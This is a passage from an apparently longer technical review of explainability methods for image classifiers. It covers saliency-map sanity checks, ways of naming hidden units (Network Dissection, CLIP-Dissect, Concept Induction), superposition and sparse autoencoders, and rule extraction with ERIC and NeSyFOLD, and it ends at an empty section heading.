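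Switching units off measures a real effect on the network, so it comes closest to a test of faithfulness. Like RULENEG, though, it fails when either of two causes is enough on its own. Suppose the score is the sum of a bed kernel and a blanket kernel, capped at 5, and both have a strength of 6. Switching off either one leaves the score at 5. The gradient is also zero, because a small change in either kernel doesn't change the score. Both methods therefore give each kernel a value of zero, even though switching the two off together would reduce the score to zero. Of the three methods, only raw activation ranks the kernels highly.

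Integrated gradients, a method usually applied to pixels, deals with this case. It starts from a baseline, such as a black image or, for the two kernels, zero activation, and gradually raises the values to those of the actual input. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change. Here the gradient is 1 for the first 5/12 of the path and 0 afterwards, so each kernel receives 6 × 5/12 = 2.5. The two results add up to the full score, but they depend on the baseline, just as the effect of switching a kernel off depends on whether "off" means zero or the kernel's usual strength. If the wall kernel is nearly always close to 10, setting it to its average would change almost nothing.

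The amount of computation probably also influences the choice. Raw activation takes one run of the network and the gradient adds one backward pass, but switching off 512 kernels one at a time means recomputing the later layers 512 times.

### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

Heat maps are easy to believe because they often highlight what a person would have highlighted. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network's training. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down, and made a new map at each stage. Inception v3, a large network for recognising objects, took 17 stages to randomise completely. If a map still looked the same after the last stage, the original map could not have shown what the network had learned.

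The methods they tested included guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient for each pixel but discards negative values as it works back through the network. This makes the resulting maps much sharper. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies such a map by the Grad-CAM heat map.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | map changed |
| Grad-CAM | map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | map stayed much the same |
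| Guided Grad-CAM | map stayed much the same |
| Gradient × input | outline of the object remained, but the signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | outline of the object remained, but the signs changed |

Grad-CAM's result was less clear than it appears in the table, because on one measure of image similarity its maps for Inception v3 scored about as high as those of guided backpropagation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, as it might if the network had learned to recognise digits.

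Adebayo and colleagues also ran the photographs through an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output looked very similar to some of the heat maps. Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that guided backpropagation gave almost identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph of both animals, which fits the idea that the method mostly traces the contents of the image.

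Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which leaves an image's outline visible in the saliency map even if the gradient is replaced by random numbers, especially when the image has a black background. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that this multiplication carries the input's pattern into the map, but also found that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

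The earliest reply, Sundararajan and Taly's *A Note about* (2018), answered a workshop version of the study and defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They traced the apparent similarity between the original and randomised maps to two choices in the analysis. The workshop version had ignored the signs of the values, and it had counted black pixels, which always receive zero when the baseline is a black image. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, so any two such maps would agree on most of the image. With the signs kept, the correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly added that this did not show the method to be trustworthy. The full study later reported results both with and without signs. A reader who sees only brightness can still mistake a map from a random network for one from a trained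 network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the task and used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these images, because their maps highlighted the relevant object in a trained network and looked different in a random one. When a picture has a single object in the middle, a good map may be hard to tell apart from an outline of the object. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead changed the maps by making the possible labels compete for each pixel. LRP and gradient × input both passed with this change.

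Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), five of whom had helped to invent LRP, give the most thorough defence in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how quickly the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which had done worse under randomisation, clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

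Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. First, noise does very well on the randomisation test because two noisy maps do not resemble each other. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the strongest activations below them in place, and these tend to dominate the output whatever the new weights are. They prove that if one of two equally large groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other and makes a positive contribution, the chance that random weights let the weaker group match or exceed that contribution is only about 3%. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its shape when the upper layers are randomised.

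This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test. But their argument about surviving activations works best while the lower layers are intact, and the guided backpropagation maps in the 2018 study still hadn't changed once every layer was random. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring also has a weakness, because it gives the network images unlike those it was trained on.

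Researchers still use both the maps and the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new kind of image classifier, found that its maps changed, and took this as a sign that they highlight what the model actually responds to. The test doesn't establish this, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them. LRP is also still being developed. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies it to a model's individual operations instead of its layers, to make it work on any model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), an evaluation on numerical predictions rather than photographs, notes that the basic rule is nearly equivalent to gradient × input in networks like those described here, so the rule probably also tends to reproduce the input's outline. Sawant and Krejčí accept that a heat map can show what the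 output is sensitive to, but they use interventions inside the network as evidence of how it computes the output.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only which part of an image affected the label, not which of its features did, as with the mattress and the striped blanket earlier. *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability* (Mileo, 2023) gives the example of a dog's highlighted paw, where the paw's shape, colour or surroundings might have decided the label.

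People often infer for themselves what the network detected in a highlighted region, sometimes correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair. They inferred that the network was relying on gender. The training images supported this, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. But the researchers supplied the word "gender" themselves, and the heat maps alone would have fitted a network that relied on hats or glasses equally well.

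The method adds up the kernels' weighted activations at each position, so the heat map doesn't show which kernels contributed. Suppose a network judges from a photograph whether a patient is in pain, and one kernel responds to closed eyes and another to open eyes. If either has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, the cell over the eye gets a value of 2. The heat map highlights the eye in both cases but doesn't show whether it is closed. Listing the kernels that contributed to that cell would distinguish the two cases, if someone had already worked out which kernel responds to closed eyes.

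## How does a hot-spot get a name?

To name a unit, someone has to compare its activations on many photographs with something that already has a name. This may be a person's own judgement, outlines that people have drawn around objects, examples of a concept, a model trained on captions, or an ontology.

### Photographs, masks and probes

The simplest method, as in the bedroom example, is to show a person the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. People can answer with any word they know, but they don't see the photographs that activate the unit more weakly. If kernel 54 responds most strongly to beds and more weakly to sofas, they will write "bed", and any sofa that takes the kernel above its threshold will then count as a bed.

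Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the person's impression with a measurement. It needs photographs in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to a bed, a lamp, a wall and so on. The program enlarges a kernel's feature map to the size of the photograph, keeps only the pixels where the activation is above a high threshold, and compares this active area with the marked area for each concept. The score is the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them. If a kernel is active on 40 pixels, the bed covers 50, and 30 pixels are in both, the score for "bed" is

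$$\frac{30}{40 + 50 - 30} = 0.5.$$

For each concept, the program adds up the intersections over the whole collection and divides that total by the total of the unions. It then names the kernel after the concept with the highest score.

A score of 0.5 would be very high in practice. Bau and colleagues set each threshold so that only 0.5% of a kernel's activations exceed it, and they accept a name at any score above 0.04. The cut-off has to be low, because a kernel that is active on 0.5% of all pixels can't score more than 0.05 for a concept that covers 10% of them, even if every active pixel falls on the concept. But a low cut-off also means that a kernel can be named after a concept when most of its active area lies outside that concept.

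With any fixed vocabulary, a kernel that responds to headboards will probably get the name "bed" if nobody has marked headboards. The method also needs a feature map. Units in the last layers of many networks produce only one number for the whole photograph, so they have no active area to compare.

A concept probe starts from the word instead of the unit. To make one for "pillow", researchers collect photographs with and without pillows, record the activations of a whole layer for each photograph, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe gives each unit a weight and predicts a pillow when

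$$w \cdot a + b > 0,$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. The concept label now belongs to the direction $w$, a particular mixture of units, so a probe can find a concept to which no single unit responds. Ribeiro and Leite tie probes of this kind to the terms of an ontology, and Rabold and colleagues use a similar concept analysis to supply facts for learned rules.

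Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers placed in hidden layers and point out that finding information in a layer doesn't explain how the network uses it. The pillow probe may also be detecting something other than pillows. If most of the pillow photographs show bedrooms, a probe that detects bedrooms will do nearly as well as one that detects pillows.

### Words from a model trained on captions

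CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar lists of numbers. It can therefore estimate how well any word matches any photograph. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses these estimates to name units without labelled images. It scores each word on a list against every photograph in a collection, then picks the word whose scores best follow the unit's activations on those photographs. If a unit has activations of 9, 7, 0 and 1 on four photographs, a word with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 fits it well.

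This saves a lot of annotation, but the naming now depends on a second neural network whose choices are unexplained. The words can also be poor. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) ran CLIP-Dissect on a scene classifier with the 20,000 most common English words. It produced only 22 different labels for 64 units. Seven units got "restaurants", although the classifier had no such category, and one got "mississauga", a Canadian city.

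### Concept Induction

Dalal, Hitzler and their co-workers at Kansas State University use logic instead of the second network. Their method, Concept Induction, looks for a description that fits the photographs that activate a unit but not those that leave it inactive.

Dalal and colleagues tried the method on a ResNet50V2, a standard convolutional network, which they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, kitchens, highways and skyscrapers. The network classified 86% of its validation images correctly. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have listed the objects in each picture, but the network did not use those lists in training. The researchers then examined the network's last hidden layer, which has 64 units that each produce one number per photograph.

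To choose the examples for a unit, the researchers ran 1,370 photographs through the network and noted the unit's highest activation. They used photographs that reached at least 80% of that maximum as positive examples and those that reached at most 20% as negative examples. For a unit with a maximum of 10, positive examples had activations of 8 or more, and negative examples had activations of 2 or less. They left out the photographs in between, so the method describes what activates the unit strongly but has no examples from the middle of its range.

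The reasoning uses description logic, a family of formal languages for stating which classes things belong to and how the classes relate. Some statements in the background knowledge come from the object lists, such as "photograph 17 contains a pillow". Others come from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, such as "every pillow is a furnishing". Together, these two statements imply that photograph 17 contains a furnishing, although no annotator wrote that.

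If $K$ is the background knowledge and $E$ a candidate description, $K \models E(p)$ means that $E$ follows for photograph $p$. The ideal description follows for every positive example in the set $P$ and for no negative example in the set $N$. Usually there isn't one, so the program, ECII, ranks the candidates by their coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}.$$

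If a description fits 3 of 4 positive photographs and 1 of 6 negative ones, its coverage is (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8. The description with the highest coverage becomes the unit's label. A label can combine two classes, as in "mountain and bushes".

Anyone who doubts a label can trace which object in which photograph made it fit, which is impossible with CLIP-Dissect. But coverage is a weak guide to whether a label is right, because the positive set is usually much smaller than the negative set. With 5 positives and 1,000 negatives, a description that fits no photograph would have a coverage of 1,000/1,005, or 0.995. All 50 labels that Dalal and colleagues print have a coverage of at least 0.96. (The other 14 units were never active.) The label "paper towels and jar" has a coverage of 0.999, but none of 87 new photographs of paper towels and jars activated its unit.

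### Testing the labels on new images

Because of failures like this one, Dalal and colleagues treat each label as a hypothesis. They search Google Images for the label, download up to 200 pictures and run 80% of them through the network. If at least 80% of those pictures activate the unit, they count the label as confirmed. For example, ECII labelled unit 1 "crosswalk", and 165 of 186 new pictures of crosswalks (88.7%) activated it, compared with 28.9% of the pictures for the other labels.

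The captions to the results define "activating" a unit as exceeding 80% of the maximum, but many of the same percentages reappear in a later table as the share of pictures with any activation above zero, so the test was probably much easier to pass than the captions suggest. The test also ignores how often other pictures activate the unit. The label "central reservation" passed because 95.5% of the pictures of central reservations activated its unit, although 85.0% of all other pictures did too.

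The remaining 20% of the pictures go into a second test, which does account for the other pictures. The Mann–Whitney U test ranks all the pictures by how strongly they activate the unit and checks whether the pictures for its label rank higher than chance would allow. Unit 1 passed easily, with an average activation of 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for everything else. A unit can also pass with a small difference. The unit labelled "slope" averaged 1.59 for slopes and 1.37 for other pictures, which gave a p-value of 0.02.

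Dalal and colleagues ran the same tests on labels from CLIP-Dissect and from GPT-4, a large language model. They gave GPT-4 the object lists, not the photographs, for a unit's positive examples and a selection of its negative examples, and asked which objects or general scenarios were in the first group but not the second.

| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
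| Units that also passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different labels among those | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| Concepts tested with probes | 69 | 22 | 21 |
| Average accuracy of linear probes | 91.5% | 91.6% | 87.6% |

The third row is a new count from the printed results. The journal article gives 19 for Concept Induction in one place and 18 in another, and the shorter conference version, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues), gives 18. Both papers give 12 for GPT-4, apparently by subtracting the two failed units from 14 labels, but the labels of those two units passed on other units. One of the failures may be a misprint, since a z-score of −2.4 normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, not the 0.164 in the table.

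Dalal and colleagues rank Concept Induction first because it produced the most distinct labels, but GPT-4 named more units, so the ranking depends on what one counts. For building an argument, the content of the labels probably matters more than either number. Only two of GPT-4's 14 labels, "Bicycle" and "Toilet Brush", name an object. The others name scenes, and several, such as "Bedroom" and "Kitchen", are the network's own output categories, which lead to rules like "bedroom if bedroom" that explain nothing. Most of Concept Induction's labels name things found in a scene, such as a night table or a shower stall, so a rule that uses them at least offers a reason.

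The probes don't separate the methods as clearly. Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect did about equally well, and GPT-4 did somewhat worse. Dalal and colleagues also report that Concept Induction's best 22 concepts averaged 96%, but choosing the best third of almost any list would raise its average.

The most important negative result is that 30 of the 50 labels Concept Induction proposed, one for each active unit, failed on new pictures. Some probably failed because of the pictures. Most of the crosswalk pictures that didn't activate unit 1, for example, were computer-generated, unlike anything in ADE20K. Others failed because of the ranking. ECII ranked "night table" first for unit 50, but only 65.6% of night table pictures activated the unit, while 99.4% of pillow pictures did. "Pillow" was among ECII's top three labels for that unit.

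A second image experiment went better. Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the procedure on a different network, InceptionV3, with photographs from the SUN2012 collection. They confirmed the labels of 32 out of 64 units, and 29 passed the statistical test. Five of the 32 fell below 80% on the held-back pictures, so some of the confirmations were marginal. Six units shared the label "snowy mountain", which was again one of the network's output categories.

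Neither test can distinguish a unit that responds to an object from one that responds to the object's usual surroundings. A search for "night table" mostly returns night tables beside beds. For unit 3 of the first network, the labels "night table" (Concept Induction), "dresser" (CLIP-Dissect) and "Bedroom" (GPT-4) all passed both tests, and 98.2% of pictures of pillows also activated the unit. It may respond to any of these, or to something else that bedrooms share. Finding out would require pictures of night tables in shops and of bedrooms without night tables, as the curtain example required beds without curtains.

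Dalal and colleagues also asked people which words they preferred, for groups of photographs rather than for units. Participants saw eight photographs of one kind of scene and eight of another, with two lists of seven concepts, and chose the list that better described the difference. Over 45 pairs of groups, the 265 participants who passed the attention checks chose lists written by people over ECII's lists 83% of the time and over GPT-4's 69% of the time. They chose GPT-4's lists over ECII's 63% of the time. For a group of bakery photographs, ECII listed objects but missed the idea of a bakery, which GPT-4 included. But GPT-4 also offered "Public Transport" for a comparison between beauty salons and forest paths. The participants were judging plausibility, and the scene words they liked also make an explanation of a scene classifier circular.

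### Error margins

A confirmed label still leaves open how far to trust it on a new photograph. Dalal and colleagues therefore attach an error margin to each label, which is the share of pictures without the concept that activate the unit anyway. They measure it at four levels, namely any activation at all and activations above 20%, 40% and 60% of the unit's maximum. For "central reservation", the margin falls from 85.0% to 58.0%, 19.7% and 2.9%. A higher threshold clearly removes false alarms. It must also miss more of the real central reservations, but Dalal and colleagues report the hits only for the lowest level, so the cost isn't known. (The tutorial by Dalal and colleagues uses "error margin" for the difference between the two shares, so that a larger margin is better.)

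Dalal and colleagues also overinterpret these numbers in the journal version. The margin for "buffet" above 20% of the maximum is 12.4%, and they conclude that when the unit reaches that level, the detection of a buffet is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is a share of the photographs without buffets, and most photographs have no buffet. If 20 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and all 20 activate the unit, about 121 of the other 980 do too. In that case 86% of the 141 detections are wrong, and the sentence "there is a buffet (error 12%)" would badly mislead a reader.

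To check whether the margins hold on other images, the researchers paid online workers to complete the object lists for 1,050 ADE20K photographs. They then tested whether false alarms were rarer on ADE20K than in the Google pictures, for 33 concepts at four levels each. The difference was significant in 72 of the 132 comparisons. But in 21 of those 72, the reported share of false alarms is higher on ADE20K, presumably because the test compared whole sets of activations and not the shares above the threshold. For "crosswalk" above 40% of the maximum, the margin from Google was 1.5% and the actual share on ADE20K was 9.8%.

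Dalal and colleagues then compared the significant concepts as a group at each level. They report that every level passed, but the p-value for the highest level is 0.058, just above their limit of 0.05. Overall, the margins held up well at low thresholds and poorly at high ones, which is inconvenient because only the high thresholds bring false alarms down to a few per cent for most single units.

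### From photographs to news

In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) adapted the procedure to a network that sorts short news reports into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The network was an LSTM, a design that processes text one word at a time, and its accuracy was about 90%. As before, they examined a layer of 64 units near the output and split the reports at 80% and 20% of each unit's maximum activation.

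The naming step now used word frequencies instead of description logic. For each unit, a program picked out the words that were unusually frequent in the positive reports, dropped those also common in the negative ones, and looked up the rest in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. This produced labels for 53 units. For each of these, GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences containing the unit's concepts and 20 without them, half for each stage of testing.

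Of the 53 labels, 31 passed the first stage, 25 of these passed again on the other sentences, and 23 of the 25 were statistically significant. Each stage used ten sentences per group, so a label met the 80% threshold if at least eight of them activated its unit. Most of the significant results have the same z-score, −3.7796, the most extreme possible when comparing ten sentences with ten others. This score means every sentence with the concepts activated the unit more strongly than every sentence without them.

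This result is less decisive than it looks because the comparison was easy. Several units have the label "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad". One of their printed test sentences reports a car bomb in Baghdad, and the contrasting sentence is about a university team that predicts the weather. A unit that responds to world news in general would also pass this test. To support the narrower label, the contrasting sentences would have to include world news from elsewhere, such as an election in Chile.

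The dictionary also introduced errors. Several units have the label "oil, lipid", although the oil in business news is petroleum and a lipid is a fat. The test sentences still activated some of these units, perhaps because they contained the word "oil". If so, these labels passed the tests even though "lipid" is wrong.

### When one word is not enough

All these methods assume that a unit has one best word, which is not true of polysemantic units. Suppose that the kernel in the Network Dissection example is also active on 40 pixels in a photograph of a road, and that 30 of them fall on the road itself, which covers 50 pixels. Its score for "bed" falls from 0.5 to 30/(80 + 50 − 30) = 0.3, and its score for "road" is also 0.3. Both scores are far above the cut-off, but the kernel gets only one of the two names. If that name is "bed", the symbolic layer will wrongly report a bed when the kernel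 responds to a road.

Unit 18 of Dalal and colleagues' first network may respond to two unrelated things. Concept Induction labelled it "slope", GPT-4 labelled it "Outdoor Scenery" and CLIP-Dissect labelled it "dining". All three labels were confirmed and passed the statistical test. The first two fit together, but dining has little to do with either. However, the unit is weakly active on around 70% of all pictures, so the tests may be too lenient to reject a wrong label.

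Sawant and Krejčí explain polysemantic units by superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has units. Suppose that a layer has two units and has to represent three concepts:

| Concept in the photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| bed | 1 | 0 |
| crosswalk | 0 | 1 |
| teapot | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit 1 responds to both beds and teapots, so neither word alone is an accurate name for it. Later layers can still distinguish beds from teapots by also using unit 2, as long as few concepts appear together. A photograph with a faint bed and a faint crosswalk, each at a strength of 0.7, activates both units at 0.7, just as a teapot does, so the network can't distinguish that photograph from one of a teapot. Since photographs rarely combine beds and crosswalks, the network loses little accuracy by sharing units between concepts.

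The probe results are consistent with this. The label "utensils canister and body" was among those that failed, because only 7.2% of the matching pictures activated its unit. Yet a linear probe that used all 64 units recognised "body" with 90% accuracy, so the information was in the layer but not in the labelled unit.

Dalal and colleagues tried to use several units at once. There are $2^{64}$ possible groups of 64 units, so they combined only units whose labels were related. Four units had labels connected with skyscrapers. Requiring more of them to be active at the same time made the detection much more selective:

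| Units that must all be active | Skyscraper pictures that qualify | Other pictures that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Requiring all four units to be active cuts the false alarm rate to about a quarter of the rate for unit 22 alone, but misses nearly a fifth of the skyscrapers. A symbolic layer can express this as a simple rule that joins the four units with "and". But the method finds such groups only when single units already have related labels, so it can't recover a concept that no unit's label mentions.

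Sparse autoencoders look for the mixtures directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. It turns the list of activations $a$ into a longer list of features $z$, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

$$z = \max(0, Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Vz + c.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $V$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to keep the following sum small:

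$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. With three features for the two units above, the autoencoder could learn one each for beds, crosswalks and teapots. The hot-spot is then a feature instead of a unit. A feature corresponds to a direction in the layer, much like the direction a probe finds, but the autoencoder learns it without anyone choosing the concepts in advance.

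Sawant and Krejčí describe sparse autoencoders as a way to separate tangled activations into features that people can interpret. Their review focuses on transformers, the design behind large language models, so it offers little direct evidence about the convolutional image classifiers in this chain. The autoencoder also doesn't name the features. Someone still has to look at the photographs that activate a feature most, or apply one of the other naming methods, and the tests of the resulting labels have the same weaknesses as before. Because the rebuilt activations only approximate the originals, an explanation based on features leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

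The penalty on features can also produce wrong answers. In the two-unit example, the activations 0.7 and 0.7 may come from a teapot or from a faint bed and a faint crosswalk. Rebuilding them from the teapot feature takes a value of 1, while using the bed and crosswalk features takes 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, which incurs a larger penalty. The autoencoder will therefore tend to activate the teapot feature in both cases, and a rule that depends on the bed feature will fail for a photograph that does contain a faint bed.

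## How do named hot-spots become an argument for one output?

If the kernels named bed, wall and lamp are active for a photograph that the network has classified as a bedroom, an argument for that classification also needs a rule connecting those names to the label. The invented bedroom example used a ready-made rule, but real systems either learn their rules from labelled photographs or take them from subject experts.

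### Growing a decision tree

ERIC learns its rules from a table of true-or-false values with one row per training photograph. To build the table, Townsend and colleagues ran the photographs through a network and recorded which of the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer were active for each one. They completed each row with the label the network gave, right or wrong, because the rules are meant to imitate the network.

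A program then grows a decision tree from the table. At each branch it picks the kernel that best separates the labels, using a measure of how mixed a group of photographs is:

$$G = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the group with label $c$. A group with only one label scores 0. Suppose there are twelve photographs, four each of desert roads, forest roads and streets, so that $G$ is 0.67. A tree-top kernel is active for all four forest roads and one street. Splitting on this kernel gives a group of five that scores 0.32 and a group of seven that scores 0.49, or 0.42 on average. If no other kernel gives a lower average, the tree branches here. A crowd kernel might then separate the three remaining streets from the four desert roads.

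Each path through the tree becomes a rule. One is "desert road if no tree tops and no crowd", which mentions nothing found in a desert. It works only because the network has three labels to choose from. Some of ERIC's actual rules also rely on what is absent. One gives "street" for a crowd without grass, and another gives "desert road" for grass without any of three kinds of tree. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that people wouldn't reason this way, but consider it reasonable for a network trained on only three kinds of road.

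Their translations of the rules into words also contain an error. They translate rule 7 as "grey", "tree tops" and "animal" leading to "forest", but the printed rule 7 leads to "street". Neither of the two forest rules they print matches the translation, because one requires the grey kernel to be inactive and the other requires the tree-top kernel to be inactive. A reader who saw only the translation would find it sensible.

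Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on every combination of three scenes out of five, with a new VGG-16 network for each. These are four of the ten results on test photographs:

| Scenes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Rules | Kernels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| desert road, driveway, forest road | 90.2% | 81.6% | 31 | 50 |
| desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 33 |
| desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 48 |
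| driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 47 |

The loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing to 21 percentage points, depending heavily on which scenes the network has to tell apart. These figures only loosely constrain fidelity, which Townsend and colleagues show only in a graph. With accuracies of 90.2% for the network and 81.6% for the rules, the two could agree on anything from 71.8% to 91.4% of the photographs. With accuracies of 81.5% and 81.4%, the range is even wider, from 62.9% to 99.9%, because the two could be making almost the same mistakes or entirely different ones.

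Longer rules raised both accuracy and fidelity, but they also made the rule set larger. The 31 rules in the first row already contain 171 conditions, an average of about 5.5 per rule.

ERIC can also explain a kernel in the last layer by the kernels in the layer before it. The argument could then go beyond "there are tree tops" to include what made the tree-top kernel active. However, accuracy fell as Townsend and colleagues added layers, because each one required binarising more kernels, and the size of the rule set grew exponentially.

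### Rules with exceptions

A tree has to repeat the conditions near its root in every rule that passes through them. NeSyFOLD avoids much of this repetition by using a different learning program, FOLD-SE-M, which produces general rules with exceptions. The standard example is the rule that something flies if it is a bird and not a penguin.

Padalkar and colleagues first binarise the kernels, but not quite as ERIC does. They measure a kernel's strength by the square root of the sum of its squared activations. A bed kernel with 8.2 in one cell then has a strength of 8.2, while one with 0.82 in each of ten cells has a strength of only 2.6, so a concentrated response counts for more than a scattered one. (Townsend and colleagues preferred the plain sum because it gave higher fidelity in their early experiments.) The threshold is

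$$\theta_k = 0.6\,\bar{s}_k + 0.7\,\sigma_k,$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the kernel's mean strength over the training photographs and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation. A kernel with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 becomes active above 4.4.

FOLD-SE-M then looks for conditions that cover many photographs of one class and few of the others. Suppose that the bed kernel is active for all five bedrooms in a small collection, and also for one bathroom with a pile of towels. The program starts with "bedroom if bed". To deal with the bathroom, it swaps the two groups and looks for a condition that covers the bathroom but not the bedrooms. The sink kernel is active for the bathroom, but also for a bedroom with a washbasin, so the exception needs an exception of its own. In that bedroom the pillow kernel is active, which gives:

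- bedroom if bed and not exception 1
- exception 1 if sink and not pillow

Two settings limit this process. One is the maximum ratio of wrongly to rightly covered photographs allowed for the general part of a rule, and the other is the minimum number of photographs a rule must cover.

The conditions start out as kernel numbers. NeSyFOLD names them automatically, using photographs in which people have outlined the objects. For each kernel in the rules, it takes the ten photographs that activate the kernel most and measures what share of the active area each concept fills. The label combines the concept with the largest share and any others that come close. If cabinets fill 0.5 of the area and doors fill 0.4, the label may be "cabinets1 door1", where the numbers distinguish kernels with similar labels.

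Unlike Network Dissection's score, this score does not depend on how much of the concept lies outside the active area, so it probably favours large things such as walls and floors. Padalkar and colleagues checked the labels by looking at the active areas in test photographs, and counted a label as right if any of its concepts was visible. Longer labels therefore did better, but a condition that means "cabinets or a door or both" makes a weaker argument.

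### Printing a proof

NeSyFOLD's rules form an answer set program, which is a logic program that can use negation as failure. To explain one photograph, Padalkar and colleagues list its active kernels as facts and ask s(CASP), an interpreter for such programs, which class the photograph belongs to. The interpreter starts from a possible answer and works backwards through the rules until it reaches the facts. It can then print the steps as a proof. (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta mention in a workshop paper that FOLD-SE-M's own interpreter can also produce a justification.)

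For the bedroom with the washbasin, the proof would look roughly like this:

- The photograph shows a bedroom, because
  - the bed kernel is active, and
  - exception 1 does not apply, because
    - the pillow kernel is active.

This is more informative than a list of active kernels because it gives each kernel's role in the argument and lets a doubtful reader challenge a particular step. It is also much shorter than the rule set. Padalkar and colleagues argue that the size of the rule set therefore matters less to someone examining a single prediction.

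But the order of the rules can hide part of the argument. The interpreter reads FOLD-SE-M's list from the top and assigns the class given by the first rule that fits. Suppose the first rule is "bathroom if bathtub" and the second is "bedroom if bed". A photograph gets the label "bedroom" only if its bathtub kernel is inactive, but that condition doesn't appear in the second rule and wouldn't appear in a proof that used only that rule. Each rule in ERIC's trees contains all the conditions on its path, so NeSyFOLD's rules are shorter partly because some of their conditions are implied by the order.

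A more serious limitation is that the proof supports the rules' answer, which may not be the network's. Padalkar and colleagues present the rules as a replacement for all the layers after the last convolutional one. For this combined system the proof is exact, because the rules really do produce the label. For the original network, the proof is relevant only when the two agree, as this selection of their results shows:

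| Task | Network accuracy | Fidelity: ERIC | Fidelity: NeSyFOLD | Conditions: ERIC | Conditions: NeSyFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89% | 93% | 52 | 28 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 82% | 85% | 118 | 49 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 65% | 67% | 171 | 131 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 39% | 46% | 208 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 75% | 626 | 418 |

When the task is to sort images into ten kinds of room, more than half of NeSyFOLD's proofs support a label that the network didn't give. This mismatch also occurs when the network is accurate. The traffic-sign network was 98% accurate, but the rules' output still differed from the network's on a quarter of the images.

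NeSyFOLD did better than ERIC on every task, but it isn't clear how much of this is due to FOLD-SE-M. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its results from earlier papers. The two groups also used different networks, at least for the road scenes. Townsend and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, while Padalkar and colleagues started from one already trained on a large collection of photographs. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, NeSyFOLD's network was 96% accurate and its rules were 92% accurate. Those rules had 26 conditions, compared with 127 in ERIC's.

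Fewer conditions don't always mean fewer kernels to name. For two kinds of room, NeSyFOLD used 16 kernels on average and ERIC used 11.

### Training the network to be easier to explain

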